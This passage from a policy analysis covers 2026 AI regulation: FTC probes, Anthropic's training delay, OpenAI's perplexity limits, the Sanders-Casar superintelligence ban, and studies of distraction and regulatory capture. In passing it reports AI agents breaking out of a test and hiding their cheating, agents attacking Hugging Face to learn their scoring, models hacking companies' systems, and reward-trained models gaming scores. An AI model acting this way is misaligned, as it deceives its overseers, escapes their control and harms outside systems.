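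Congress had passed no law on pacing by early December. Within days of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much stricter bill that would ban superintelligence. The exemption also remained in dispute. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a joint slowdown counted as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

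The FTC relied on its existing powers. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers in April that it would pursue deceptive claims about AI but should not become a general AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). Three days after Amodei's September essay, Ferguson questioned whether companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. The two requests can be consistent, since a company that wants everyone to slow down may prefer a law but ask for an exemption in case Congress does nothing. Ferguson's suspicion would be better founded if the companies sought an exemption while opposing the law.

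In mid-October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

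These actions gave Wimbish and Dayen some of what they wanted, and suggest that warning about AI has not protected Anthropic much from its regulators. But consumer protection law mostly deals with misleading claims and harmful practices, and gives the FTC no obvious way to set the pace of AI research across the industry.

### Anthropic's delay and the dispute over how to measure a limit

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026) reported the announcement on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while Anthropic improved its security and safety work, but smaller-scale research continued.

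Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from a computer model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It suggests that the six-week delay in one Anthropic training run would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research goes on. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The group wants all AI research and development paused as soon as possible, so it has no reason to flatter Anthropic. The estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about how AI research will speed up.

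Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period. For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. The aim is to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's model favours this idea over the training delay:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
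|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians assume that developers keep to the waiting period as AI research accelerates. How the longer wait would affect the ranking depends on which model regulators use as the baseline for "significantly more capable." If they compared each new model with the best in the world, mainly the leader would have to wait. If they compared it with the developer's own previous model, followers would too.

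Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which suggests that investors did not see it as a great sacrifice. The rise may have had other causes, but together with the two-to-three-day estimate it makes the training delay weak evidence that Anthropic was putting safety ahead of profit. Amodei's position on state laws is stronger evidence. He wrote that federal rules should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. That contradicts the draft bill leaked in October and gives up a benefit that other large developers had sought.

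On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs would agree on how far AI could exceed human ability and have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

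They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Under a limit, developers would not be allowed to go below a set perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

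This proposal is a capability ceiling, at least until developers pass the safety check, so it could help a company in second place catch up. It would also be an agreement among competitors to limit their products, the kind Felstead thinks is most likely to be illegal without government action.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. A lab that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model this way without breaking the rule.

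Kaplan's company had more to lose from a limit than its trailing competitors did, but his objection is sound. Models trained by reward sometimes pursue the score instead of what their developers want, as Clark's boat-racing agent did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seemed to be seeking information about how OpenAI scored them. A limit that encouraged more of this training could make models harder to control without any measured increase in their ability.

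## Proposals to ban superintelligence

Amodei's proposal for a slower pace and OpenAI's proposal for capability limits would both let companies build superintelligence eventually. Other people want governments to ban it, and most of them don't sell AI. The capture argument rests on the premise that companies spread alarm for profit, so it doesn't apply well to these people. A ban could still help some companies, whether or not its supporters intend that.

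### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. An accompanying note described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and pointed out that many leading companies aim to build it within a decade.

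Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*). He is right if developers can realistically meet the conditions. But the statement named nobody to judge whether scientists agree, and if the judge set a strict standard, a few worried experts could block the technology indefinitely.

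The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no earlier open letter about AI safety had drawn such a broad group.

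The institute's list of notable signatories includes two AI company executives, Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and mentions researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 statement about extinction. Signing the new statement, unlike the earlier one, would have meant calling on their companies to give up a central goal. Their absence is consistent with a commercial motive, but also with a sincere belief that someone less careful would build superintelligence anyway.

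### What Sanders and Casar proposed

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. They based their case more on recent incidents than on a forecast. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, cites the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July and quotes Casar's complaint that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

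Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the later bill instead covers systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

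The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and reports that another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside the company that made it.

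A separate clause would immediately pause work on "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. This second stage resembles the licence Altman requested in 2023.

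People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This matters because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Failing to foresee a banned trait would not normally count as recklessness, but a developer that trained a much larger model knowing it might acquire one could risk prosecution.

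### Support and prospects

Some employees of companies that sell AI supported the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Neither would obviously profit from a ban on his employer's main project.

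The sponsors have political rather than commercial interests. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quotes Sanders as saying, six weeks before the midterm elections, that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interprets the announcement as evidence that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. An alarming claim can win votes for a politician just as it can win customers for a company, so the lack of a commercial motive does not make the warning disinterested.

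The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Trump, by contrast, had said the day before the bill's introduction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and neither chamber had passed it by early December. It will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

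### Do models already on sale have the banned traits?

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw today's AI. Whether it would do so depends on the trait and on how a court would read it.

**Automating or greatly accelerating AI research.** GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Current models have this trait if the bill counts automating part of the process, but not if it means the whole process.

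"Greatly accelerate" is harder to settle. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. If AI caused just over half of the increase, it sped up progress by about 15% at the low end of that range, 50% at the central estimate and 100% at the high end. A court could reasonably call a 100% speedup "great" and a 15% speedup modest.

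Reason's case is strong on hacking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems. Some of those models were unreleased, but widely available models, such as the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had passed the exploit test that Anthropic ran during the Fable dispute. If that ability counts, a university could be guilty of possession for having a copy of an open-weight model.

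A ban on AI that can deceive humans, if read broadly, would cover any chatbot that can bluff at cards or write a convincing scam email. A narrower version would cover only models that deceive the people supervising them, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they tried to hide their cheating. Even that version might cover current models, since developers cannot promise that a model will never mislead its users.

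The sponsors acknowledge that existing models have some of these traits. Reason quotes their press release, which says that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and they see this as the reason to act. They also have a good reason to ban precursors instead of waiting for superintelligence itself, because no regulator can safely test whether a system is able to disempower humanity. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. Under the first summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might avoid a ban on a model by removing them.

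That answers the claim that the sponsors made a careless mistake, but it confirms that the bill could take leading products off the market. A law with that effect needs a stronger public defence than a promise to stop a future technology. More precise wording would help only partly, because even a carefully drafted limit would fall close to models in use today. Anthropic's own safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, with AI as a plausible cause, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

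The main definition has a similar problem, because "human cognitive performance" could mean that of an average adult or the best expert, and the result also depends on which tasks a regulator counts. AI can now prove famous theorems but still fails at tasks most people find easy. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, called the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking" in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He feared that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. An official who wanted to punish one company could choose the tasks its model did best on.

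### A ban on recursive self-improvement

In early November, the day after METR published its estimate, Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on it should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. He said the restriction would last until people had better control of the situation, which makes it less drastic than the permanent ban. In September, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had announced a broader AI bill that included a temporary ban on recursive AI, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

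Asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger Act. But Reason notes that the Act uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute offers a usable distinction. It uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing share of research that companies delegate to AI, and reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention.

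A ban on full automation would not affect current practice, and a company could comply by having one employee approve whatever the AI proposed. A limit on the share of automated work would take effect sooner. If Congress had set it at 25%, Anthropic would have exceeded it by August. Companies would have an incentive to count the work differently, so inspectors would need access to internal records. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days avoids some of this difficulty, because it is easier for an inspector to check when a developer first used a new model in research than how much the model contributed.

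### Would a ban help incumbents?

The regulatory capture argument fits a ban on superintelligence poorly, because the leading companies have raised money and signed enormous computing contracts in the expectation of far more capable AI, and a ban would destroy much of that expected value. If they thought a ban would make them richer, some of them should be lobbying for it, but none of the leading developers has endorsed the Act. Casar said that people in the technology industry had objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. Sanders makes the opposite accusation of capture, writing in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that the industry has spent more than $185 million "to make sure government does nothing". If his total includes Anthropic's political donations, part of that money supported candidates who wanted safeguards.

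A critic could still argue that the bill would preserve the leaders' advantage in the products that remain legal. Suppose a large developer already sells a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, while a start-up's best model used 5 × 10²⁴. During the pause, the start-up could not double its training run without reaching the threshold. The large developer could not train a better model either, but if the pause stopped only development, it could keep selling its existing model, which used 200 times as much computation as the start-up's. Better methods would let the start-up improve below the threshold, though probably not enough to catch up quickly. A slow government would prolong the advantage. New York took nine months after its governor signed the RAISE Act to make the first full-time hire at its AI office, and an entire federal department would take longer to staff.

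The ban on precursor traits would have the opposite effect. If the large developer's model can automate research or hack, the developer would have to withdraw or weaken it. The start-up's smaller model, if it had none of these traits, might then be among the best legally on sale. A ban on recursive self-improvement would also hurt the leading developers more than most of their competitors, because their models are the most capable of research. It would do the most harm to start-ups whose whole business is recursive self-improvement.

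The answer depends mainly on whether officials let existing frontier models stay on sale, and then on how long the pause lasts and what a charter costs. At the computing prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, so many small companies would need a charter unless they were exempted. The first companies to receive charters could also lobby to make later ones harder to get. That danger would exist even if Congress dropped the ban on superintelligence, because it comes from the chartering system.

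A ban could benefit foreign incumbents. Marcus called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". "Guarantee" is too strong, because China might accept limits of its own. The Act would also keep Chinese models with banned traits out of the American market and require the new department to seek international agreements. But until such an agreement existed, Chinese developers could sell those models everywhere else, while the Act would bar American companies from developing superintelligence.

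### How the companies' positions differ from a ban

Several company heads have said they would slow down or stop under certain conditions. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders collected some of their statements in a press release about an earlier proposal to halt new data centres. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. A month later, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Musk said he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chiefs were also urging the United Nations to act in the week of the bill's introduction.

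The Act would meet half of Hassabis's condition, since every American company would have to stop at once. It would not bind other countries, and Trump has refused to work with China on the subject. The company heads can therefore oppose the Act without contradicting themselves, though a promise that depends on Chinese cooperation commits them to little while China is not cooperating.

The sponsors also cite promises with no such condition. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors said in a September press release that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. The claim was unfair to Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos from the public in April, but the company had not stopped training more capable models.

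The proposals differ most over whether anyone could ever build superintelligence legally. Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who would make permission depend on proof of control:

| Proposal | When a developer could build superintelligence | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | After scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Unspecified |
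| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Never, unless the law changes | Congress |
| Aguirre's wording | After showing "with high assurance" that it can align, control and oversee the system | An independent authority |
| Anthropic's June framework | After required tests, if they reveal no significant risk of catastrophe | Evaluators and an agency, possibly with a court |
| OpenAI's November limits | After showing adequate safeguards at each level of ability | Labs would agree on the limits |

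A testing rule lets a company sell its product if it satisfies the evaluators, so the company can keep its business plan. Aguirre's version also allows this in principle, but it puts the burden of proof on the developer, while Anthropic's leaked draft bill would put it on the government. His rule and the Act would forbid the same systems unless researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence. In that case, the authority in Aguirre's proposal could permit them, while the Act would still require a vote in Congress.

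## What experiments, interviews and text analyses have measured

People on every side of these policy debates claim that talk of superintelligence frightens voters, distracts politicians from harms AI already causes, or persuades them to let companies write the rules. Researchers have studied the public with experiments and polls, but apparently no one has published an experiment on lawmakers. The evidence about lawmakers comes from interviews, hearings, news reports and public comments, which show what companies argue for but seldom whether their arguments change a law.

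### The distraction argument

Critics have complained since 2023 that warnings of extinction draw attention away from existing problems such as biased software, misinformation and the loss of privacy. A *Nature* editorial made this argument, and so did Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument from articles like these. Slightly shortened, it goes:

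1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It also lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, lets companies steer those debates towards future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

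For each effect in the first premise, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they thought the release of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives were prominent in the debate, but tobacco and energy executives had also dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Companies still had to deal with present harms that damaged their brands. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate. Among politicians, Governor Newsom signed several California bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks.

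Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that talk of existential risk could cause some distraction. Newsom's choices are good evidence against the claim that politicians ignore present harms. The paper also cites evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising. This is weaker support, because interest in almost everything about AI grew after ChatGPT, and interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

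Some resources, such as hearing time, are also fixed. The Senate subcommittee that questioned Altman held six hearings on the oversight of AI in two years, so time spent on models that copy themselves left less for hiring software. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. His affiliation is a good reason to check the paper's evidence, but it doesn't affect the logic.

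### Three experiments with news headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick ones that fitted the results.

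One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

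The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the existential headlines. A dash means the article reports no such result. If none of the 69 hypotheses were true, three or four would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after that adjustment.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
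|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

As expected, people who read headlines about existential risks thought AI more capable of causing such catastrophes. In Study 1 they also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what we would see if existential risks distracted people from immediate ones.

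Only one result favours the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Study 3 instead found a small rise that could easily be chance. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a drop of 0.1 but probably not one of 0.4.

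Study 3 largely repeated Study 2, but it had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement about each kind of outcome, whereas Study 2 gave them one statement chosen at random. Study 3 is the more reliable of the two because it had more participants and used more statements. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

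Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. People are unlikely to consider biased software as significant as a catastrophe for humanity, so many participants may not have taken the impact question literally. The drop in Study 2 appeared on that same question, which is another reason not to rely on that drop.

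The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public much less worried about present harms. That finding may not carry over to legislators, and the experiments are a poor test of whether it does, because legislators hear the same warnings repeatedly from people they know and must choose which bills get a hearing. A senator could remain as worried as ever about both present harms and the harms in the warnings, but have time for only one bill.

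The headlines also varied the kind of risk but not how soon it might arrive, so the experiments cannot show the effect of saying that superintelligence is two years away. They did not compare a warning from a company head with the same warning from an academic either. In Study 2, Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies, which is closer to lawmaking, but their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

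### What policy experts described in early 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 to learn how companies approach lawmakers. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. They did not seek interviews with anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

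Experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 of the interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence through universities in 10, and control of information in nine. The interviewer had shown the experts a table of possible mechanisms and asked which were most relevant, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table.

In their examples of agenda-setting, the experts described companies telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, that safety conflicts with innovation, and that open-source AI drives economic growth. None of the examples included warnings about superintelligence. Some experts thought companies used voluntary promises, such as Anthropic's policy for managing catastrophic risks, to set a template for later regulation. One described executives who opposed regulation telling policymakers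 that the engineers who build AI are not afraid of it because they understand how it works. These executives were using their expertise to reassure officials, whereas people who make the capture argument usually accuse executives of frightening officials.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it. One thought companies were not yet trying to build barriers because they had not yet turned AI into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, since the leading companies now sell AI on a huge scale. The other thought legal barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point about frontier models, which almost no one can afford to train regardless of the rules, but it does not apply to rules that cover smaller models.

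Most of the experts interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. They gave these views in early 2024, before California's legislature passed SB 1047 and before the White House restricted any models. The country had few AI rules at the time, so there was little for companies to capture except the decision not to make more. The experts also disagreed about what regulation should achieve. They named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. The strict test defines capture as a departure from the public interest, but specialists do not agree on what the public interest is.

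### What companies argue in news reports

The AI Accountability Lab listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to hype, and searched for them in 100 articles, finding 249 reported cases. Its researchers took 25 of the articles from a collection they had already made and sampled the other 75 from Reuters coverage of three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. In many cases, companies reportedly broke existing laws or interpreted them in a disputed way. Most of these laws concerned competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

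In 49 of the articles, the researchers also found an argument that made the industry's position sound reasonable. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including "the AI race", were third, and worries about competitiveness were fourth, appearing in 12 articles. None of the 11 kinds of argument the researchers identified concerns extinction, AGI or superintelligence.

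That absence is informative because the researchers wrote down each argument in their own words before grouping them, rather than using a fixed list that could have excluded extinction. The Reuters sample also included 26 articles from around the time of the British safety summit, when fear of extinction was prominent. However, the researchers were looking for arguments that justified industry influence, most of which attack regulation, so they might not have recorded a company head who warned of superintelligence and asked for a licence. The closest of their 27 mechanisms is "hyping technologies", which means promoting what AI can do on the basis of speculation. Another covers companies that play down the risks of AI, but none covers exaggerating them.

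The counts are also rough. Two researchers coded each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement until they settled on an answer or dropped the case. The choice of articles also affected the counts, since lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters.

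The researchers acknowledge that their results do not "speak to potential correlations or causal effects" of these mechanisms on regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's power as an emergency, but that conclusion would need evidence that the mechanisms affect regulation.

### What companies submit to regulators

Companies could also overwhelm officials with technical material that only a large organisation can produce or check, which scholars call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of it in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing very short ones, copies from mass campaigns and unusable files. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

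In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. This suggests that businesses were not winning by volume of evidence. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments, which mostly cited websites.

Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual companies did, although they often represent the same businesses. The researchers suggest that companies make the informal arguments and their associations supply the legal ones. A regulator who read only companies' own comments would therefore underestimate how much evidence the industry submits.

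Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work, but 64% of the research they cited from their own staff had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and the researchers suggest studying it further.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. The finding is narrow because a company that gets a private meeting has less need to write a well-referenced comment. The researchers classified sources, not arguments, so their results cannot show how many comments invoked superintelligence. They also did not check whether agencies followed the advice.

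Research on other subjects shows how difficult it is to check whether comments influenced a rule. Some studies have found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have had disproportionate influence on final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023 found that about two-thirds of the time when agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text in response. Officials often mention a comment so that they can later defend in court their decision to reject it.

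### Safety research as a reason to wait

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety research can become an argument against regulation. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who wrote in 2003 that people can reduce a law's burden on them either by avoiding it or by getting it changed. Early file-sharing networks avoided copyright law with software that made the law hard to enforce. An AI company can likewise protect its users' privacy with encryption that stops it from reading their messages, which leaves it little to hand over to investigators.

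Their examples of changing the law are closer to the superintelligence debate. Companies stress that the science of testing AI is young, then voluntarily promise to add safeguards if a model reaches some level of danger. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that this "nascency" was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that it should help improve "nascent" evaluation methods. On this account, a company can take extreme risks seriously and still use them to argue that the industry should set the standards for now.

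Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail or that companies are lying about them. The tests were immature in 2024, and a law that required a bad test could have done harm. But a company that sincerely asks lawmakers to wait should drop the request when the tests improve. Anthropic partly did this in June 2026, when it asked for compulsory testing, though it partly retreated in its draft bill that October.

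The paper analyses examples and does not count how often companies use the argument or how often it works. Senator Wiener did adopt several of Anthropic's requests on SB 1047. But Anthropic's letter made other arguments too, and Wiener also needed votes, so nobody can tell how much the argument that testing is immature mattered.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue more broadly in *The Stories We Govern By* that stories about AI's future narrow the policies governments consider. They compared a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warning of extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster technological progress, and the research philosophy of a group founded to study AI's harms to marginalised people. In their reading, each kind of story makes AI's path look inevitable and leaves only an extreme response, such as centralised control or no regulation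 at all. They did not trace the influence of any of these texts on a law. The Sanders and Casar bill is at least compatible with their view, but SB 53 is not extreme, even though some of its supporters also feared losing control of AI.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans appear to accept the warnings about AI but distrust the companies that make it. In mid-September, Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that most respondents to a Politico poll believed AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. This fits Hoes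 and Gilardi's finding that participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use to" achieve each of four goals. Some 78% said yes to "give themselves more power", and the same share said yes to replacing human workers. But 71% also said yes to scientific and medical advances, and 68% to making tasks easier. At least 49% therefore thought the companies wanted both power and scientific progress. The poll's margin of error was 2.7 points.

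The poll question was about why companies promote AI, not why they warn about it. Someone who thinks a company wants power could conclude that its warnings are a trick, or that it is building something dangerous. The results are consistent with either conclusion, so they are weak evidence that the public believes the capture argument.

Support for rules is broad, though it varies with what pollsters offer:

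- **More regulation.** The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 adults thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. It finished its interviews in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before that summer's hacks, so those events did not create the demand.
- **Safety standards.** In June, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that majorities of likely voters in both parties preferred mandatory standards to a deregulatory approach. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
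- **A slower pace.** In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gave the share who thought so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.
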